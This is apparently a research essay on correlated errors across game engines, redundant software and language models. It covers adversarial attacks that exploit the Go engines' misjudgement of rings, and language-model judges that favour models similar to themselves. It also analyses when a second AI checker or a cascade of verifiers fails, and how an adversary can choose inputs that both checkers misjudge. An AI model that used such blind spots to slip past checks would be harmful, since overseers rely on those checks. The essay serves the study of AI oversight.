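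Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 games, including games played by versions of AlphaGo and the finals of professional tournaments. The table shows the percentage of games in which they found at least one failure when the programs didn't search.

| Program | Wrong evaluation, one stone | Wrong evaluation, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
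| KataGo | 99 | 100 | 70 | 92 |
| Leela Zero | 90 | 98 | 92 | 97 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| CGI | 100 | 100 | 87 | 96 |

These numbers make the networks look more fragile than they are. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions, and a single failure among them counted against the network. The attack tried an average of about 128,000 positions per game to make KataGo choose a losing move. The table also doesn't show that the programs fail on the same positions, because the researchers searched for each program's failures separately.

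The networks are vulnerable partly because they rely heavily on the most recent moves, which they receive as input along with the board. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's suggestions over two different orders of the recent moves, the attack's success rate with one stone fell from 84% to 58% on one set of games. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move.

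Search helped, but not immediately. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the attack changed KataGo's move to a losing one as follows:

| KataGo's visits | One stone | Up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Even 50 visits is fewer than KataGo needs to be superhuman, by Wang and colleagues' estimate, and far fewer than most people use for analysis. The success rates could be much lower with more visits.

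### Which of these mistakes people can see

Lan and colleagues then showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and came to the same conclusion about the rest after more thought and some discussion.

The amateurs also judged whether the engine's new move was a mistake. They recognised every mistake the networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search. The researchers explain that an engine that looks ahead avoids clearly wrong moves, so its remaining errors are subtler. In one example, KataGo with 100 visits failed to save a group of stones, and the amateurs could hardly tell that the group would die.

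The players probably recognised more mistakes than they would have when checking an engine in practice, because they also saw the move the engine had preferred before the change. They were experienced, so the result doesn't support the paper's claim that the errors are obvious even to beginners.

The 70% figure is rough because it comes from only three players, but it is the most relevant one for anyone who supervises an engine, since people normally run engines with search. Search seems to first remove the mistakes that a person would have caught. Rings are an important exception, because KataGo misjudges them even with ten million visits, while a beginner may see the danger.

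Sometimes a much weaker program can recognise these mistakes too. Lan and colleagues repeated the attack on NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. Their network had won all 1,000 games against a conventional search program, yet in 10 of the 20 games they attacked, they found a mistake by the network that that program could recognise.

### Equal positions that people don't play equally well

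People have consistent difficulties of their own. In the study of 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates as equal, Park compared the results of Lichess games with what the players' ratings predicted. Some positions consistently favoured White and others Black. If the positions were equally easy for both sides, any differences from the predictions would be random.

To test this, Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and measured each position separately in each group, comparing it only with others from the same opening. A position that scored one point better for White than those others in the first group scored about 0.69 points better in the second. Chance would give a figure near zero, and random measurement error explains why it is below one. The pattern reappeared in games from June 2026, eight months later, including games between accounts that weren't in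 the original analysis.

The typical imbalance is about two percentage points, but in 71 positions it was at least five percentage points in the same direction in both groups. A 50-point rating advantage would give an imbalance of about five percentage points. Some of these positions contain sharp tactics, while others are quiet. Leela also rated all 71 as equal, though in a short search and by a looser criterion, so a quirk of Stockfish's evaluation probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

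In the 71 positions, the side that does worse also spent about 67% more time on its next move than the favoured side, after adjusting for the time control and the move number. This suggests that it has a harder task, but the difference could also arise because players who choose an opening may have prepared it at home, while their opponents have to work out the replies during the game. Park's data can't separate these explanations. The study also didn't measure the quality of the moves, so it doesn't identify the mistakes behind the worse results.

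An engine's evaluation of 0.00 doesn't mean that two equally strong people have equal chances. Most of these were fast amateur games, so the imbalances may be smaller in serious tournament play.

In Go, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals make more errors as a balanced game moves through the late middlegame, while a mixed group of engines keeps its error rate low. Much of this difference is surely real, because people can keep track of only so many fights at once. But the study used KataGo to identify errors. If the other engines misjudge a position in the same way as KataGo, their moves are counted as correct, and a professional who judged the position better would be marked as making an error.

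### How often engines choose human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess engines choose the same moves as people. They used Lichess games between players rated from 1100 to 1900, leaving out the first moves and any played in severe time trouble. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, depending on its search depth, and Leela matched up to 46%. The researchers also trained Maia, a network similar in design to Leela, to predict human moves, and it matched up to 53%.

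The strongest version of Leela tested chose the same move as the deepest-searching Stockfish in 47% of positions, and the same move as the Maia model trained on players rated around 1900 in 63%. By this measure, Leela is closer to a model of amateur play than to the other superhuman engine. Some of this may be because Leela and Maia have similar network designs. Maia also gives the most typical human move, which is easier to match than individual players' moves.

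These figures are a poor measure of shared mistakes, because many of the matches are good or obvious moves, such as taking back a piece. All the engines matched people more often when one move was much better than the others. Leela and Maia both tended to match people less often as the human move got worse, but Maia was still almost always better than Leela at predicting large mistakes. So a self-play engine can often choose the same good moves as people without making the same blunders.

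Weakening an engine doesn't make its mistakes more human. Limiting Stockfish's search made it worse at predicting the moves of weak players as well as strong ones. One of the strongest versions was the best at predicting the moves of amateurs rated 1100, even though it plays far better than they do.

People's mistakes are partly predictable, however. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict when a player would make a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and it did clearly better than simpler methods. It also did clearly better at predicting whether a large share of players would go wrong in a popular position. People therefore share blind spots, so asking a second person about a position isn't a fully independent check either.

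*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes some possible reasons. People tend to overlook good moves that go backwards or are near the edge of the board, and they favour moves that follow rules from chess lessons. Compared with Leela, Maia castled more often and brought out its pieces more readily, as those lessons recommend. The results for backward and edge moves were mixed. Engines don't favour moves for following these rules, so they can help catch this kind of human error.

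### Moves that both people and engines overlook

Some positions are hard for both people and engines. Go players collect problems whose solution is a brilliant, unexpected move. Lan and colleagues mention that developers have used these problems to find positions where a network gives the best move a probability of almost zero. Most people miss these moves too, and even an amateur who knows the answer can find the engine's losing move reasonable.

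Plaskett's puzzle in chess is similar, since several leading grandmasters and Leela failed to solve it. In both games, the winning move looks bad until the player looks several moves further ahead. A person and an engine that both use first impressions to choose which moves to examine can therefore miss it for much the same reason, even if they learned the game in different ways.

*Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) gives indirect evidence of this, using a program trained to predict which moves people would call brilliant. When the researchers artificially lowered Maia's estimate of the winning chances after a move, the program became slightly more likely to classify the move as brilliant. People seem to admire moves whose strength is hard to see, and Maia, which was trained on human games, can help identify them.

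Fights between groups of stones can also be hard for both people and engines. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's creator says that races to capture are so varied that professionals find many of them difficult even after a lifetime of study. KataGo learns the ordinary ones reasonably well because they occur often in self-play, but it fails in some rarer ones involving rings, even where people consider them simple. An engine can therefore fail because a fight is difficult, as it is for people, or because similar fights were rare in its training.

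### Why professionals missed the ring weakness

Professionals studied with KataGo for years, apparently without noticing that it misjudges rings. People can evaluate many of these positions correctly once they see them, so the misjudgement wasn't shared, but professionals had no reason to look for them. KataGo's creator estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. At that rate, a player who reviews 500 games a year would expect to see fewer than one every two years. The player would then also have to notice that KataGo was wrong, and not assume that they had missed something themselves.

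A person who can recognise an engine's error may still not find it unaided. Pelrine could beat KataGo without help, but only after studying games in which a computer had found the weakness. A reviewer who waits for errors to turn up in ordinary games may miss a weakness for years, and will do much better examining suspicious positions produced by a search.

People may also leave some errors unexamined because of how they use engines. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed Lichess players who used an engine to analyse their games against computer opponents. Those who analysed their losses later played more accurately against people, but those who analysed their wins showed no improvement. A player who learns little from analysing wins may be less likely to notice when the engine misjudges a won game.

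### Whether players take over an engine's errors

People who learn from engines could gradually pick up the engines' blind spots. They have changed how they play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that how often people's Go moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. Move quality barely changed for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs. Access to the programs seems to have caused much of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players in the army, who had no access to an AlphaZero-style program, didn't improve significantly,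 while players with access did.

Professionals weren't just memorising moves. About 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence in the data. Professionals also replied better to opponents who had departed from the engine's recommendations.

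This is good evidence that people learned something general, but it can't show whether they also learned errors. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to measure the quality of play, so a player who copied one of its mistakes would appear to have improved. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, has the same problem because it defines the program's choice as the best move. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves of each game, but the adversary's rings usually take much longer to build.

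Engines' influence on human play may also be smaller than it first appeared. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that the burst of change in openings in 2018 was brief and modest by historical standards. Cerioli and colleagues did find a lasting change, with professionals since 2016 leaving more fights unresolved at the same time, as engines do. But this trend began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and it is a change in style rather than a mistake.

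The clearest evidence that people can inherit a machine's errors comes from outside games. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants who did a simulated medical task with a biased AI kept making its errors after its advice stopped. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified ten tissue samples of a type on which the AI gave wrong advice, then five more of that type without the advice. According to the title, warning people that the AI could make mistakes reduced the effect.

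Go professionals might reject many of an engine's errors, because they are much more expert than people doing an unfamiliar task and can test the engine's advice by playing out the moves. But they also know the engine is far stronger than they are, which gives them a good reason to accept a move they don't understand.

Researchers could use existing game records to test whether professionals copied errors from programs. They would look for moves that the programs of 2017 and 2018 recommended but much stronger current programs reject, and count how often professionals played them each year. A rise followed by a fall would suggest that players had copied the errors and later corrected them. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It would miss any error that the old and new programs share, so researchers would need exact solutions or careful human analysis to find those.

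## Correlated errors in redundant software and in language models

Hardly anyone has counted how often two game engines fail on the same positions. Researchers have counted shared failures in safety-critical software and in language models, and they have a mathematical explanation of why separately built systems fail on the same inputs.

The software research began with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental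 Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention that the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and that the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that versions of a program written by separate teams will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

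Imagine that a very large number of programmers each write a version of the same program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of versions that get it wrong. This is also the probability that the input defeats a version picked at random. If someone picks two versions at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

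where E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. E[θ]² is the rate that independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so independence would predict joint failures on 0.005², or 0.0025%. But all the failures fall within the same 1% of inputs, where both versions fail together a quarter of the time. The actual joint failure rate is therefore 0.25%, a hundred times as high. If one version fails, the input must be a difficult one, so the chance that the other version also fails rises from 0.5% to 50%.

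The excess depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on its average. If θ is 0.4 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the other half, two versions fail together on 26% of inputs, instead of the 25% expected if their failures were independent.

Adding more versions may not help much. In the example with the difficult 1%, a majority of three versions is wrong on half of those inputs, as often as a single version. If θ were 0.6 on those inputs, the majority would be wrong on 64.8% of them, and one version would be better than three. Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail and the average failure rate is 0.02%. To get below one failure in a billion, five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the model requires 17.

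### Using different methods

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that whether an input is difficult depends partly on how people develop the software. For example, Go programs trained by self-play misjudge many rings of stones that a beginner would judge correctly.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each method of development its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, then

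P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose each method has its own difficult 1% of inputs, where θ is 0.5. If these two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. But the overlap has to be very small for the pair to do as well as independent versions. If a tenth of the inputs that are difficult for A are also difficult for B, the joint failure rate is 0.025%, ten times the rate for independent versions.

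The quality of each method also matters. In *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, Feldt (1998) tested the theory on a set of program versions and found that more varied design decisions don't guarantee fewer joint failures when some decisions are better than others. A version made by a poor method can fail on so many inputs that it shares more failures with a good version than a second good version would.

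### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly by asking 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a small anti-missile program. The program takes simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with each other.

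Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

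In some pairs, one program failed every test that the other failed. For example, one of the California programs failed all 323 tests that one of the Virginia programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one test. The California program was right on 99.9% of all the tests, so one could not tell from its overall record that it would be such a poor check on the Virginia program.

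Many of the shared failures came from subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't quite true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be because testing catches unusual slips more easily than common misunderstandings.

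Redundancy still helped on average. The average failure rate was 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that voted. But Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where they removed 82 faults from six versions before accepting them and found only one identical pair among those faults.

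In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also say that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because many of their programs' joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team hadn't reported how often its programs failed together, so its experiment couldn't show that they failed independently.

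Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the versions make the same error, because different errors produce a disagreement that reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but the warning would still be useful to someone using a second program as a check. The distinction between identical and different errors didn't matter in this experiment, because voting on each of the 241 outputs separately gave the same results.

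Better evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in it. This makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students, although all these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Another critic, Michael Lyu, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in a later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

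### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, systems that use a language model to write and run code. The agents used 23 models and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those also passed all of the million tests that followed.

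Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The ratio is this low mainly because one program failed on 10,469 tests, which accounts for about 85 of the expected 115. Without that program, the ratio would be about 14.

The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

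The paper doesn't report how many programs failed on each test, but its totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 tests and two others both failed on another 10. This pattern would be very close to the example with the difficult 1%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ would be about 0.4 on 0.04% of the inputs and tiny almost everywhere else.

Changing the programming language hardly reduced shared failures. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 tests. Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs written by different agents.

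Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they conclude that redundancy is useful despite the correlation. But if 18 programs did share those 419 failures, the shared failures account for about 157 of the average of 387. In that case, voting reduced the shared failures only from 157 to 131, while it removed practically all of the other 230, which came from mistakes that few programs made.

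The experiment used one specification, with a single attempt for each combination of agent, model and language, so the exact numbers would change in a repeat. The overall pattern is the same as with the students.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

A language model answering a multiple-choice question can be wrong in several ways, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that takes this into account:

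κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to the probabilities it gives them, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong answers. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

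Suppose each question has four options and both models are right 70% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 3%, so c_exp is 0.52. If the models in fact agree on 76% of the questions, κ is 0.24 / 0.48, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues used κ to study judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges marked many models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

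One judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Using a judge from another family doesn't fully remove this bias, because judges also favoured unrelated models that made similar mistakes.

A stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two made different mistakes.

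Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked a simpler question: when two models are both wrong, how often do they choose the same wrong answer? They used two public collections of test results:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

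The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Writers of multiple-choice questions usually try to include some plausible wrong answers, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than these figures suggest.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but some other pairs also agreed surprisingly often. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two.

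Both studies found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. One possible reason, which Knight and Leveson suggested for software, is that improvement first removes the mistakes unique to each system and leaves those that many systems share. Wrong answer keys could also produce part of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

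The models in these studies are far behind today's best, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Errors inside the models

Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, their internal states might provide more independent evidence than their answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this with 15 open models from five families in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*.

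They gave the models true and false claims from five collections and recorded each model's yes-or-no answers. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to tell true claims from false ones. For each pair of models, they measured how often both accepted the same false claim. This joint rate is the rate expected if the errors were independent, plus an extra amount due to correlation. The table gives the averages for one type of probe, after adjusting so that the answers and the probes accepted the same number of claims.

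| | If errors were independent | Added by correlation | Both accept a false claim | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors than the answers did, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 versus 0.25). That difference is too small to mean much, but with another type of probe the gap was larger and clearer, at 0.12.

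Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for less than half of the shared errors, so reducing it modestly has little effect on their number. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

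They also adapted the consistency checks that researchers had used on chess engines. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error, even without an answer key to check against. On three of the collections, between 8% and 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models both accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, just as swapping the colours doesn't expose an engine that always misjudges a fortress.

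The models had to answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. This is a little like testing a game engine without search, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

### How far the comparison with game engines goes

Language models from different companies are less independent than they look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what they may share, including training text, base models, training methods and tools. Switching companies changes some of these, but usually not the text, because most companies train on much the same public material. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It found that at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same errors.

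Some game engines share training data too. Stockfish, for example, learns from Leela's evaluations. But KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer all misjudge rings of stones, even though each learned from its own games and they share only a training method.

The game results show that a shared blind spot doesn't require shared data, which is their most useful contribution to research on language models. Two companies' models could have the same weaknesses even if they were trained on completely different text, because they learned in the same way or because the same problems are hard for both.

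The game results can't show how much of the similarity between language models comes from their training text, because these models share both the text and much of the training method. To separate the two causes, researchers could train some models with the same method on different text and others with different methods on the same text, then compare their errors. This would be expensive with large models but feasible with small ones.

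The numbers don't apply to game engines either. The studies of language models used fixed sets of questions, while an adversary found the ring weakness by searching for it. A rare shared blind spot also has little effect on the correlation between two engines' errors. Suppose both engines misjudge one position in 10,000 because it contains a ring, and each also errs independently on 2% of all other positions. The correlation is then only about 0.005. The engines look independent by that measure, but someone who knows how to build rings could beat both of them, and comparing their judgments wouldn't reveal the mistake.

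## How much a second AI adds as a checker

A second engine's agreement makes the first engine's verdict more likely to be right, by an amount that depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose again that engines A and B each err on 2% of positions. If their errors are independent, B's agreement makes A about 48 times less likely to be wrong. If they make the same mistake on 1% of positions, B's agreement only halves the risk that A is wrong.

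### What agreement is worth

Assume that when both engines err, they give the same wrong verdict. They then agree whenever both are right and whenever both are wrong, so the chance that an agreed verdict is wrong is

P(both wrong) / (P(both wrong) + P(both right))

If two engines are each wrong on 2% of positions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of positions and both are right on 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. They agree on 0.9608 of positions, and they are wrong on about 0.04% of those (0.0004 / 0.9608).

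Now suppose both engines err together on 1% of positions and each errs alone on another 1%. Both are then right on 97% of positions, so they agree on 98%. When they agree, they are wrong about 1.02% of the time (0.01 / 0.98). Someone who wrongly assumed their errors were independent would underestimate this risk about 25-fold.

Disagreement is much more informative than agreement. In the second case, the engines disagree on 2% of positions, and A is wrong in half of these, so a disagreement raises the chance that A is wrong from 2% to 50%. Correlation between the engines' errors makes disagreements rarer but doesn't change the 50% figure, because the two engines are equally accurate.

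A person who reviewed the 200 disagreements in 10,000 positions would find half of A's errors, while a person who reviewed 200 random positions would find about four of them.

Language models may do slightly worse than this example. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes and found that the less accurate probe disagreed with the more accurate one on an average of 39% or 43% of the latter's errors, depending on the type of probe.

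### Adding more checkers

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how well it works to accept an answer only if many checkers approve it, when the checkers tend to miss the same errors. In one example, half of the original answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two checks is 0.3.

| Checks passed | Answers still wrong, if checks were independent | Answers still wrong, in Han's example |
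|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first check removes most of the easy errors. The remaining errors are the ones most likely to fool this kind of checker, so each further check helps less. These numbers come from a mathematical model, but Han cites a measurement that fits it. Nine leading judge models from seven families together gave about as much information as two independent votes.

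If some errors get past every available checker, extra checks eventually stop helping. Suppose half of engine A's errors do, and the checkers never reject a correct verdict. Even unlimited checks would leave about 1.01% of approved verdicts wrong, barely below the 1.02% that B achieves alone. If the checkers sometimes reject correct verdicts, more checks can raise the error rate among approved verdicts, because they remove correct ones while the wrong ones that are hardest to detect still pass.

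How well a checker performs also depends on which model made the errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 language models that answered questions with 15 that checked the answers, and found that the wrong answers of stronger models were harder to reject. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A checker that does well on a weak model's mistakes may therefore do badly on a strong model's.

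The checker should be tested on errors that the first system actually makes. Ghanem suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on those errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the checker misses half of the first system's errors but a tenth of the independent source's, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 would mean the two systems fail independently.

### When an opponent chooses the positions

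These calculations assume that positions arise as they do in ordinary use. Suppose instead that an opponent can steer some share of the positions into rings, which both engines always misjudge. The table gives the chance that two engines are wrong when they agree, for two different pairs. Outside rings, one pair errs independently and the other errs together on 1% of positions.

| Positions steered into a ring | Errors otherwise independent | Errors otherwise correlated |
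|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 1.02% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 51% | 51% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Without an opponent, the independent pair is about 25 times safer than the other pair. Once the opponent controls a tenth of the positions, the two pairs are almost equally unsafe. If the opponent controls all of them, the engines always agree and are always wrong, so comparing their answers catches no errors.

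Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the same problem for programs that detect intruders on a computer network. The chance that two detectors both miss the next attack depends on how often each type of attack occurs, which the attackers control. They therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. They also warn that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. Similarly, a weaker Go program that judged rings correctly would be a better check on KataGo in these positions than a stronger one that misjudged them.

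The trained adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo can make a second Go program look like a safer checker than it is. Those programs may have avoided some traps because they play in a different style, but a checker doesn't choose the moves and has to evaluate KataGo's position when the ring is already on the board.

A group of AI systems is harder for an opponent to fool if the systems have different weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose measuring this difficulty as the smallest number of inputs that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. For example, if the target is to fool 17 of 20 models, the score is 1/20, or 0.05, when one input fools all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, when each model needs its own input.

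The researchers tested the measure on programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups whose members differed in both architecture and training were harder to fool with a few altered images than groups whose members differed only in their random starting settings. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on labels from a single "teacher" network. This reduced the number of images needed to fool 85% of the group, although each program alone was about as easy to fool as before.

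Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or of a Claude Opus model. They didn't test game engines, but the result is a reason for caution about Stockfish, whose network learns from Leela's scores. Each engine could become stronger while it became easier to fool both with the same position.

If two engines give incompatible verdicts on a position, at least one is wrong, even if an opponent chose the position. But agreement proves little, because the opponent can choose positions that both engines misjudge in the same way. The opponent can also cause false alarms by choosing positions that only the checker misjudges. On using one AI to look for errors in another's economic theory, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) similarly notes that a failed attempt to refute a claim doesn't certify it, and that a false step both AIs accept will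 pass unnoticed.

### Ways to make a check more independent

Changing the checker can help, but the available methods differ greatly in what they cost and which errors they can catch.

| Method | What the evidence suggests | Cost | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different architecture | A transformer trained on its own games still misjudged rings. | Training a new network | The weakness comes from the training method or from how networks generalise. |
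| Different search | Stockfish and Leela have each found moves that the other missed. | Low if a second engine already exists | Both engines misjudge the position and the correction lies too deep. |
| Different training data or opponents | A team of varied players solved more hard chess puzzles, but few extra fortresses. | High, especially if each opponent needs its own training | A new variation differs too much from the training examples. |
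| More computation | KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the adversary with ten million visits per move. | Over an hour per move at that setting | The networks direct the search away from the right move. |
| Consistency checks | They can reveal serious errors when nobody knows the right answer. | A few extra evaluations per position | The engine makes the same mistake in both versions of a position. |
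| People | Three amateurs recognised 70% of the mistakes they saw from engines that searched. | Expert time | The error is subtle, or nobody knows where to look. |
| Trained adversaries | One exposed the ring weakness after professionals had used KataGo for years. | Up to 14% of KataGo's training computation | The adversary finds nothing, which doesn't show that there is nothing to find. |
| Exact methods | They give the correct result for every case they cover. | A huge database, or a precise statement of what to prove | The position has too many pieces, or the stated property leaves something out. |

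Of the methods here, only exact ones keep their guarantee when an opponent chooses the input, though some randomised checks have a similar guarantee. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the product of two large grids of zeros and ones, A and B, equals a third grid, C, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The checker picks a random column v of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times v. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B in the usual way.

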